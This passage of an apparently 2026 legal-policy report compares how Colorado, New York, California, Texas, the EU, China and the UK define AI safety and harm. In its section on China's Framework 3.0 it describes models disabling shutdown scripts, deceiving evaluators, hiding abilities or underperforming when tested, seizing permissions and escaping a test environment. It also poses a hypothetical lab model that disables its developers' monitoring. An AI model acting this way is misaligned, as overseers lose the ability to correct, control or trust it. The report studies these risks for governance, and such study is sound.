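Colorado's legislators soon decided to replace this definition. They first delayed S.B. 24-205 from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, arguing that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reported. After the suit, the attorney general said he wouldn't enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repeals the old text from 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. The 2024 definition therefore still formally applies for the second half of 2026.

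S.B. 26-189 drops the term. It covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision". Its central harm is an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or a much worse price, whether or not the decision was fair. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the new law ends companies' positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Section 1707 instead leaves discrimination claims to the state's existing laws and divides fault between developer and deployer.

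If the first warehouse rejects a woman in 2027, she will receive more information than most applicants get now. The company must tell her that it uses such a program and, within 30 days of rejecting her, explain what part the program played. She can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not default to the program's answer. But these disclosures concern her own case, so the company doesn't have to tell her that women were shortlisted at 0.6 times the rate of men, which she would need to know to suspect discrimination.

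The new definition also excludes advertising, so using an algorithm that shows a job advert mostly to men doesn't count as a consequential decision, even if women who don't see the advert never apply.

Neither state's AI law removes older rights. Federal employment law recognises disparate impact, so the women could sue the first warehouse in either Texas or Colorado. But from 2027, neither state's AI law will require private companies to look for unintended bias before anyone complains.

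### Self-harm and emotional dependence

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as friends or partners. New York's law regulating them took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). California's followed in January 2026. Both laws apply no matter how many users a chatbot has, and an operator can break either one even if no one has been harmed.

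#### What counts as a companion

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". To qualify, the system must remember earlier conversations or preferences to personalise the relationship, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition in California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a system to give human-like, adaptive responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

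California's definition is slightly broader than New York's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because it doesn't require memory or unsolicited prompts. The difference matters most for general assistants. Suppose a man uses one for spreadsheets during the day and talks to it about his divorce at night, and it never mentions his feelings unless he does. In California it is probably a companion chatbot. The state's exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots that people use for nothing else. In New York it probably isn't one, because it asks no unprompted questions about emotions. Its developer could also rely on New York's exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

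#### What counts as a protocol

New York and California both make it illegal to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for dealing with self-harm. New York's protocol must include "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts that a user expresses, and must refer the user to a crisis service. California's must include the same referral, along with measures to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the operator must publish the details.

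For example, suppose a user tells his chatbot that he wants to die. The chatbot displays a hotline number, then resumes playing his girlfriend and promises to wait for him in the afterlife. The operator has done the two things New York's statute lists, detection and referral. But the statute presents these as a minimum, and a court could easily find that the rest of the conversation wasn't a reasonable way of "addressing" the problem.

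The girlfriend's promise is the kind of content that the protocol required by California's S.B. 243 should prevent. But the law requires the operator to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee that it always works. The operator would argue that one failure in millions of conversations doesn't prove it had no protocol. The user's family would reply that a protocol that only provides a phone number doesn't count as one for preventing such content. Their argument seems stronger if the operator knew that such failures happened often.

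People also don't always state their plans. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" will miss someone who writes that he has given away his dog and paid his debts, though he may be in great danger. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard arguably requires more than a keyword list now that better detectors exist. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but only in its section on annual reports, which operators must file from July 2027.

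These laws do much less about emotional dependence. In New York, a companion must remind every user at least every three hours that it isn't human. California requires a reminder every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, though the reminder must also suggest a break. According to a July 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier version of S.B. 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards, which keep people hooked much as slot machines do, and to submit to regular outside audits. Legislators removed both duties before passing the bill.

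#### The 2026 additions

A year later, in September 2026, Governor Newsom signed legislation that brought audits back. It requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the laws Newsom signed that month also limit chatbot sessions.

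New York chose a list of forbidden behaviour instead. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to minors. They include:

- claiming to be human or alive, or to have human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
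- flattery and sycophancy
- using health information or personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encouraging the user to keep secrets or avoid professional help

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, calls a short turnaround. It covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, not just companions. A homework helper is exempt only if it can't discuss anything but homework. Operators must also check users' ages before offering any of these features, and can't rely on a user's own claim to be an adult. An adult who refuses the check should therefore get the restricted version too.

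The ban on suicide content is easy to defend, but the ban on flattery has no severity threshold, so telling a 15-year-old that her mediocre poem is wonderful could violate it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The twelve-hour limit may work against the law's purpose. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to kill herself and starts a new session on Wednesday by asking how many painkillers are safe to take, the chatbot should take into account what she said on Monday. Yet under the law, doing so appears to count as an unsafe feature. The operator could point out that the new law doesn't supersede the 2025 duty to make reasonable efforts against suicide, and a sensible regulator would presumably agree. The attorney general can make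 rules to settle this.

### Sexual images

In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised pictures of real people. The Commission used the Digital Services Act because the AI Act did not ban such images at the time. The AI Act's new prohibitions on them have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

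In the European Union's amended text, Article 5(1)(ba) concerns AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. One image can be enough, and nobody has to prove that the person in it suffered. Point (ba) doesn't cover cartoons, which aren't realistic, or depictions of invented adults, who aren't identifiable. Changes that don't expose more of the body, such as brightening an existing photograph, don't count as manipulation.

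#### The safeguards test

Almost any good image generator *could* make such pictures, so a new Article 5(1a) limits the ban on selling or offering these systems to two cases. The first is a system whose intended purpose is to make the images, such as an app that advertises that it can undress people. The second is a system for which all of the following are true:

- its design or capabilities make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
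- a user can get them without significant technical modification
- it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent them and correct misuse that people observe or report

A general image generator that produces a fake nude of a colleague whenever someone types a simple request therefore breaks the law if its filters are poor, even if its developer never intended this. A single result that nobody can reproduce isn't enough. It is harder to say how the law applies when a developer publishes a model and strangers remove its filters. Deleting one line of code is hardly a significant modification, but a week of retraining on new pictures probably is.

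The test gives no figure for how often safeguards may fail. If people ask a system a million times a month to undress somebody in a picture, and its filters block 99.9% of the requests, it still produces 1,000 of these images a month. The company could fairly call its filters "reasonable" if nobody else's work better, but the 1,000 people pictured would doubt that the filters "reliably prevent" such images. The duty to correct misuse may often decide these cases, because a company that leaves a well-known way around its filters open for two months will struggle to defend itself, even if the filters block nearly all requests overall.

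Article 5 prohibits a deployer from using a system only when the purpose is to make this material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate doesn't violate Article 5. The company behind the app may violate it, and the boy may have broken national criminal law.

#### The American laws

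The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is genuine or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture. For an image of an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm, which can be psychological or reputational. The Act excludes matters of public concern. For an image of a minor, the publisher must have intended to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone.

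Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

A provision in Texas's H.B. 149 applies to developers and distributors of AI systems only if they act with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing illegal sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Texas's H.B. 149 |
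|---|---|---|---|
| What the law forbids | Supplying a tool that makes the images, or professional use for that purpose | Publishing an image or threatening to; leaving it online after a valid request | Developing or distributing a tool |
| Link to the harm | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result with poor safeguards | Knowing publication, plus harm or intent | Sole intent |
| An app that only undresses people | Covered | Not covered unless someone publishes an image | Probably covered |
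| A general image generator with poor filters | Covered | Not covered unless someone publishes an image | Not covered |
| A man who keeps a fake nude of a colleague on his laptop | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

"Sole intent" is a very hard standard to meet. A developer could add a red-eye removal tool to its undressing app and argue that undressing people is no longer its only intent. A court might well reject this argument, but the EU's version avoids it because its second case doesn't depend on intent.

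### Manipulation and significant harm

Article 5 has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, and the 2026 amendment left those bans unchanged. Article 5(1)(a) applies when four things are true:

- an AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
- the aim or the effect is to distort somebody's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
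- the person takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken
- that decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the first condition with the exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't require an impaired decision. Loneliness and grief aren't listed, so a chatbot that takes advantage of a wealthy, healthy widower of 50 is covered only if it falls under (a).

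The Act doesn't define "significant harm". In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage is reversible. Suppose a shopping assistant invents a deadline and a customer buys €40 headphones she didn't want. Her loss is too small to be significant, though consumer law may help her. If the same trick makes a man already in debt borrow €20,000, the harm probably is significant.

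Article 5 is less clear about a case where a million people buy the headphones and lose €40 million between them. Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to add up the losses. Article 5(1)(b) mentions only harm to a person, which makes adding them up harder to justify.

The threshold helps individual victims in one respect, because one person's loss can meet it. The Code of Practice's entry on manipulation does not cover a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted romance fraud, but her loss is clearly significant under Article 5.

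The phrase "the aim or the effect" also makes the EU's ban much wider than its nearest American equivalent, Texas's H.B. 149, which forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. If a company trains an AI companion to maximise the time users spend talking, and the companion learns to isolate a depressed user from his friends, the company hasn't violated that section of the Texas law because it didn't aim to encourage his suicide. Under Article 5 the effect can be enough, although the authority would still have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative or exploited a listed vulnerability. From 2027, New York will classify encouraging a minor to isolate himself as an unsafe feature, even if he ignores the advice.

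### Rude, offensive and false output

A chatbot that calls an adult user an idiot breaks none of these laws. The insult denies him no job or loan, contains no sexual image, and normally won't distort his behaviour enough to harm him significantly. A racist joke is more serious, but it isn't a consequential decision either. Colorado's 2024 law had an exclusion for general chatbots, which applied only to those with a policy that "prohibits generating content that is discriminatory or harmful", but the law gave nobody a legal claim over such a joke.

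New York's list for minors bars a chatbot from flattering a 15-year-old but has no separate entry for insulting her. The list might still cover an insult as a personal opinion if the chatbot says it finds her poem dreadful, but probably not if it presents the same verdict as an assessment of the metre.

Most false output isn't covered either. A model that gets the date of a battle wrong isn't using a purposefully deceptive technique, and the mistake doesn't cause anyone significant harm. The AI Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, require labels on deepfakes and disclosure that a chatbot is a machine, but they don't require the chatbot's output to be true. If a model falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person has to rely on defamation or data protection law.

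#### The First Amendment

American legislators couldn't do much more about rudeness and falsehood, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects offensive speech and many lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. The First Amendment allows exceptions for narrow categories such as fraud, defamation, obscenity and incitement to imminent crime, and laws that stay close to these categories are the least likely to be struck down.

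Protecting children doesn't give a state unlimited power to restrict speech either. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. The 2025 ruling helps New York defend its own age checks.

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. When a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company argued that the amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 the federal judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that they were speech, and the parties later settled. The company's argument has some force even if a machine has no rights, because its users have a right to receive information. The opposing argument is that nobody chose or meant the particular words, so a dangerous chatbot is more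 like a defective product than a dangerous book.

If AI output is speech, the laws in this section face very different risks of being struck down. Anti-discrimination rules for hiring mainly regulate conduct. Notices that a chatbot isn't human are short factual disclosures, which courts often let governments require from businesses. A ban on flattery or personal opinions is much more vulnerable because it depends on what the chatbot says. A challenger could argue that it punishes praise but not criticism. New York would reply that it is regulating the design of a product for children. Its legislators evidently considered that a court might strike down part of the law, since they included a clause that would keep the rest in force.

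The limits of these laws are clearest for sexual images. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child and wasn't obscene. The EU's Article 5(1)(bb) covers realistic images of children who don't exist, and a similar American law would have to get around that ruling. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is easier to defend constitutionally because it protects identifiable people, but critics fear that its 48-hour deadline for removing images will lead websites to delete lawful pictures without checking the complaint.

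H.B. 149 has its own free-speech clause, which bars reading its main chapter as imposing a requirement that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of any person". Taken literally, this would cancel nearly every prohibition in the chapter, since any prohibition limits somebody's freedom. A court will probably read the clause more narrowly, but a developer accused of encouraging self-harm through a chatbot's words would cite it.

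States can also use older definitions instead of the new ones. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their ordinary consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Consumer deception is a long-established ground for regulating what a business tells its customers, and using it doesn't require a state to define a companion, a manipulative technique or an unsafe feature.

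## China's definition of safety through content and national security

China's AI safety rules mainly concern false or offensive chatbot output, which American legislators can do little about because of the First Amendment. Binding rules list forbidden content, and a national standard sets out how to test whether a model produces too much of it. Chinese experts have also written about AI-assisted weapons and about models that escape human control, but mostly in non-binding documents.

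### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in road safety, and "security", as in border security. English translators have to choose between the two, and they do not always make the same choice.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of GB/T 45654-2025, China's national standard for generative AI services. The standard's original English title was "Basic security requirements". CSET changed "security" to "safety" in the title and most of the text, reasoning that the standard mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET had made the same choice for TC260-003, the February 2024 technical document that the standard succeeded. This reasoning fits a chatbot that invents facts, but it fits the first risk on the standard's list, incitement to subvert state power, less well because such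 incitement is usually deliberate.

TC260, the committee behind the standard, isn't consistent in English either. It calls the standard "security requirements" but its main policy document the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. An English reader could easily think the two documents cover different subjects.

The choice of translation also changes what a reader expects a rule to do, because "safety assessment" suggests something like a crash test and "security assessment" suggests vetting by an intelligence agency. The same Chinese term has been translated both ways. Article 17 of the 2023 rules on generative AI requires a "security assessment" in the translation AGORA provides, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), while CSET calls the tests in the national standard a "safety assessment".

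Because *anquan* is so broad, Chinese documents can treat issues that English speakers would divide among several agencies as a single subject. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists invented facts, biased algorithms and stolen model weights as risks, along with foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. Such controls are plainly a matter of national security, but an engineer using ISO/IEC's Guide 51 wouldn't call them a safety hazard.

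The 2023 rules define three terms and the national standard defines seven, but neither defines *anquan*. In place of a definition, the standard lists 31 risks, and a model's answer is "qualified" if it contains none of them.

### Which documents bind

China still has no general AI law. In November 2026 the government promised to speed up work on comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Two days after that report, legislators ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). For now, the definitions are spread over several documents with different legal force.

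| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 13 (forbidden online activities) | In force | Anyone who uses a network |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (AI) | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since 15 August 2023 | Companies and people who offer these services to the public in mainland China |
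| Interim measures on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Providers of AI companions to the public in mainland China |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since 1 November 2025, but only recommended | Nobody directly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published September 2026, voluntary | Nobody |
| General AI law | Planned | Nobody yet |

The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table. In October 2025, legislators passed 14 articles of amendments that raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendments as placing AI in a fundamental national security law.

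In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) describes it more gently, as an article on the "safe and sound development of AI". The article defines no terms and gives companies no duty they could violate, although an agency could cite it to justify new rules that do bind them.

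The national standard is harder to classify as binding or voluntary. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a vendor's catalogue entry, lists it as a recommended standard, which is what the "T" in "GB/T" means. The Cybersecurity Law requires network services to follow only the mandatory parts of national standards. But the Interim Measures require some providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, and TC260 wrote the standard partly to support that filing. A provider that ignores the standard would have to convince the same authorities another way.

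Many of the companies that take this test helped to write it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET nevertheless doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### The forbidden content

Article 4 of the Interim Measures has five paragraphs. The first requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and lists prohibited content:

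- incitement to subvert the state, overturn the socialist system or split the country
- content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image
- terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity
- "fake and harmful information"

The other paragraphs are closer to European and American law. Providers must take effective measures to prevent discrimination, including in their choice of training data, and to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate. They must respect intellectual property and trade secrets, and must not endanger anyone's physical or mental health or infringe their privacy, reputation or image.

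Article 4 has no severity threshold and doesn't require anyone to suffer harm, unlike the EU's ban on manipulation and the American frontier laws. On paper, one picture that harms the nation's image is enough to violate it. A false date for a battle probably isn't covered, since information has to be harmful as well as fake. But the authorities decide what is harmful, and they might include a false date if the battle matters to the Communist Party's history.

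Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. A chatbot's provider therefore can't blame the model for its output, as a search engine's operator can say that somebody else wrote a page. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the output, correct the model, for example by retraining it, and report to the authorities. This works as an incident-reporting rule in which the incidents are outputs of forbidden text or images.

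The Measures don't apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Suppose a warehouse company uses a model internally to rank job applicants, and the model gives women lower scores. The Measures' duty to prevent discrimination probably doesn't apply, because the company doesn't offer the model to the public. The applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires automated decisions to be fair.

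### The 31 risks

The standard's Appendix A turns Article 4 into a checklist with the same structure, except that inaccuracy counts as a risk only in certain sensitive services.

| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Fewest test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 400 |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation, health | 450 |
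| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, breach of privacy, use of someone's likeness | 140 |
| A.5 Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that can't help the user | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

Four of the 31 items on the list are catch-alls, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The list can therefore cover more content when another law prohibits it, without a new edition of the standard.

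The two risks in A.5 concern services such as medical information, psychological counselling, finance and the control of critical infrastructure. If a chatbot invents the boiling point of a metal, the error is one of the 31 risks when the chatbot is helping to control a power station, but not when it is answering a teenager's question.

### How a service passes the test

The standard's Appendix B describes how to carry out the assessment. A provider, or an outside body that evaluates the service, compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad content. The questions must cover all 31 risks, every language the service supports, and every kind of output, such as text or images. Each risk in A.1 and A.2 needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so whoever compiles the bank decides how to distribute the remaining 870.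 New questions must be added at least once a month.

People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Software, such as a keyword filter or a classification model, also checks the answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Users should see far fewer bad answers than the one in ten the test allows, though the pass rate seems low for a country with strict censorship. The test applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output, before any further processing. A provider therefore can't reach 90% by adding a filter that deletes bad answers, but it may use one later to protect its customers.

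A separate test of refusals uses two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and must cover at least the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2. The other contains questions the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The evaluators choose at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and at most 5% of those from the second.

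The second limit stops a company from making its model safe by having it avoid questions. A model that changes the subject whenever somebody mentions Chinese politics would fail. But the standard doesn't guarantee a candid answer, because repeating the official account of an event counts as answering, and contradicting that account may count as harming the national image.

Suppose a company tests three versions of a chatbot with the minimum samples.

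| Check | Needed to pass | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, checked by people (of 1,000) | At least 900 | 960 | 915 | 930 |
| Clean answers, checked by software (of 1,000) | At least 900 | 970 | 925 | 940 |
| Refusals of forbidden questions (of 300) | At least 285 | 297 | 279 | 287 |
| Refusals of permitted questions (of 300) | At most 15 | 27 | 8 | 14 |
| Result | | Fails | Fails | Passes |

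Version 1 has the cleanest answers but refuses too many of the permitted questions (9%). The company loosens it to make version 2, which is more helpful but refuses only 93% of the forbidden questions. Version 3 passes both refusal tests by a question or two. To comply with the whole standard, the company must also pass other checks, such as those on its training data. People must find at least 96% of a sample of at least 4,000 training items acceptable, and the company can't use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

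#### The weight of each category

The 90% rule gives every bad answer equal weight, so a mildly rude remark about people from another province counts as much as advice that could kill someone. The result therefore depends heavily on how many questions are in each category.

Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions, with only the minimum 140 on other people's rights. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 70 of them. A model that gets all of those wrong and everything else right scores about 93% and passes, even though its answers to those questions defame people, reveal private information and endanger health. The minimum for socialist core values is 400 questions, or about 200 in the sample, so a model that gets only those wrong scores about 80% and fails.

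A provider could prevent this by adding questions on people's rights, but the standard doesn't require it to. If the provider distributed the spare 870 questions in proportion to the minimums, the model that violates rights would score about 88% and fail.

### Weapons and loss of control

None of the 31 risks mentions chemical or biological weapons, or a model acting outside human control. Those subjects appear in TC260's governance framework, which the committee has published in three versions, one each September since 2024.

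The first version mentioned loss of control mainly as an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, still emphasised "information content risks" but added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, effects on the labour market, and a scheme for grading risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In China Daily (2025), he said the framework should protect things including national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

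Framework 3.0 replaced that version in September 2026. TC260 now describes loss of control in more detail than the American state laws do. The framework says a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and models that deliberately did worse once they noticed a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores, which sounds very much like the July 2026 escape into Hugging Face.

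The Chinese framework's section on cyberattacks counts as risks both criminals who use AI and agents that form the intention to attack by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task. The Californian definition of catastrophic risk excludes most attacks that a human supervises, so the Chinese framework's wording is broader. The Chinese framework also calls for work on shared guidelines for "catastrophic risks" and warns that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can predict or control.

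But Framework 3.0 is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise AI products. That may give it influence, but a company doesn't break a rule just by ignoring its section on deception.

#### What the binding rules cover

Suppose a public chatbot explains to a terrorist the one step in making a nerve agent that he kept getting wrong. The answer endangers people's physical health and probably national security, so it very likely violates Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The provider must correct the model and report the case. The same rules apply however many people the nerve agent kills, if any.

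However, the rule applies to a model's answers, not its capability. Neither the Measures nor the standard's test addresses whether a model could significantly help an amateur build a weapon, which is the central question in the EU's Code of Practice. A test bank might contain a few questions about building weapons under terrorism or danger to health, or none. Even if it contained ten, a model that answered them all in full could still pass with a score of 99%.

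Suppose an unreleased model in a Chinese laboratory deceives its developers and disables their monitoring. The Interim Measures don't apply, because the laboratory hasn't offered the model to the public. If the model then breaks into another company's network, the break-in could fall under Article 27 of the older Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to respond to incidents that endanger cybersecurity and report them as regulations require. Article 27 probably wouldn't cover the deception alone, which can be a critical safety incident in California if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

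No binding Chinese rule described here mentions loss of control or requires developers to assess it before release. A general AI law could change this, and the framework would be an obvious source for its definitions.

### Human-like companions

The newest binding rules are the interim measures on human-like AI, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies. They cover services that simulate a human personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research tools if these don't involve such interaction, according to HKCNA's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

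The measures forbid six kinds of activity, which Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists:

- generating content that endangers national security or incites subversion or separatism
- generating content that encourages suicide or self-harm, or verbal abuse that damages a user's dignity and mental health
- coaxing users into revealing secrets or personal information
- generating content for minors that may lead to unsafe imitation, extreme emotions or bad habits
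- excessive flattery, or inducing emotional dependence or addiction, that damages a user's real relationships
- emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their interests, along with other illegal activities

China's list of prohibitions for AI companions begins with national security. The rest of the list protects the user, and some of it protects adults more than American companion laws do. For example, a companion that repeatedly calls a depressed man worthless could violate the ban on verbal abuse. By contrast, New York's list of unsafe features, which includes flattery, applies only to minors.

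The ban on flattery is ambiguous. The words about damaging real relationships could be a condition, in which case an AI companion may flatter a user excessively as long as the flattery doesn't damage those relationships. Or they could describe what excessive flattery does, in which case no evidence of damage is necessary. The second reading would be easier to enforce, since a regulator can read the chat logs but can't easily measure damage to a user's relationships.

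Providers must also remind users after more than two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up if they detect signs of dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme distress, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). They can't make replacing social contact or controlling users' psychology a goal of the service.

The definition affected companies before the measures applied. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported ten days before the start date that ByteDance and Alibaba had moved to disable customised human-like agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Both chatbots are general assistants, which the measures mostly don't cover. But a user could presumably turn a custom agent into a companion, and removing the feature was easier than finding out which agents a regulator would treat as companions.

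### Political control or broad protection

On one reading, these definitions mainly protect the Communist Party's hold on power. Both the Interim Measures and the standard list violations of socialist core values first. The provider's filter library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in that category, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination and no minimum for privacy or health. Providers must carry out a security assessment for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a criterion better suited to identifying politically sensitive services than dangerous ones.

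The Cybersecurity Law grades harm in a similar order. It requires network operators to protect their systems according to five ranks, which apply to networks in general, not AI in particular. A CSET note explains that an attack that does exceptionally severe harm to individuals, but doesn't threaten social order, the public interest or national security, is only rank 2. Any threat to national security puts an attack in rank 3 or higher.

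Good evidence also supports the opposite reading. The standard lists more kinds of discrimination than violations of socialist core values, and it requires at least as many test questions for each kind of discrimination as for each violation. Half of the eight core-value risks, including terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, would worry most governments. Providers must get consent before training on personal information, and must let users switch off training on their conversations, for example within four clicks. Parents must be able to limit their children's use. The companion rules cover loneliness and manipulation, and the framework covers risks that barely appeared in Chinese documents three years ago.

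Both readings are right about different parts of the system. The rules do more than censor, since they also protect users, and much of that protection is binding. But political content is the only subject that appears in the statute, the Interim Measures and the companion rules and is also compulsory in both halves of the standard's test. The most serious frontier risks appear mainly in voluntary guidance.

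The two aims can also conflict. Suppose a factory leaks a toxic chemical, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the local water is safe. A frank answer could protect her health, but officials might call it false and harmful information that undermines social stability. The Interim Measures protect both health and stability but have no rule for choosing between them. If the chatbot refuses to answer, she can complain to the authorities under Article 18, but the same authorities decide which information is harmful.

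## The United Kingdom's use of principles and sector laws

Britain has no general AI law either, and there is no government bill for one. Its binding definitions of safety and harm come from statutes on particular subjects, such as self-driving cars and online platforms. For the most advanced models, it relies on policy statements and voluntary testing.

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, made a similar commitment. The government still hadn't introduced such a law by October 2026, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), an 18 November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, confirms that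 the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI.

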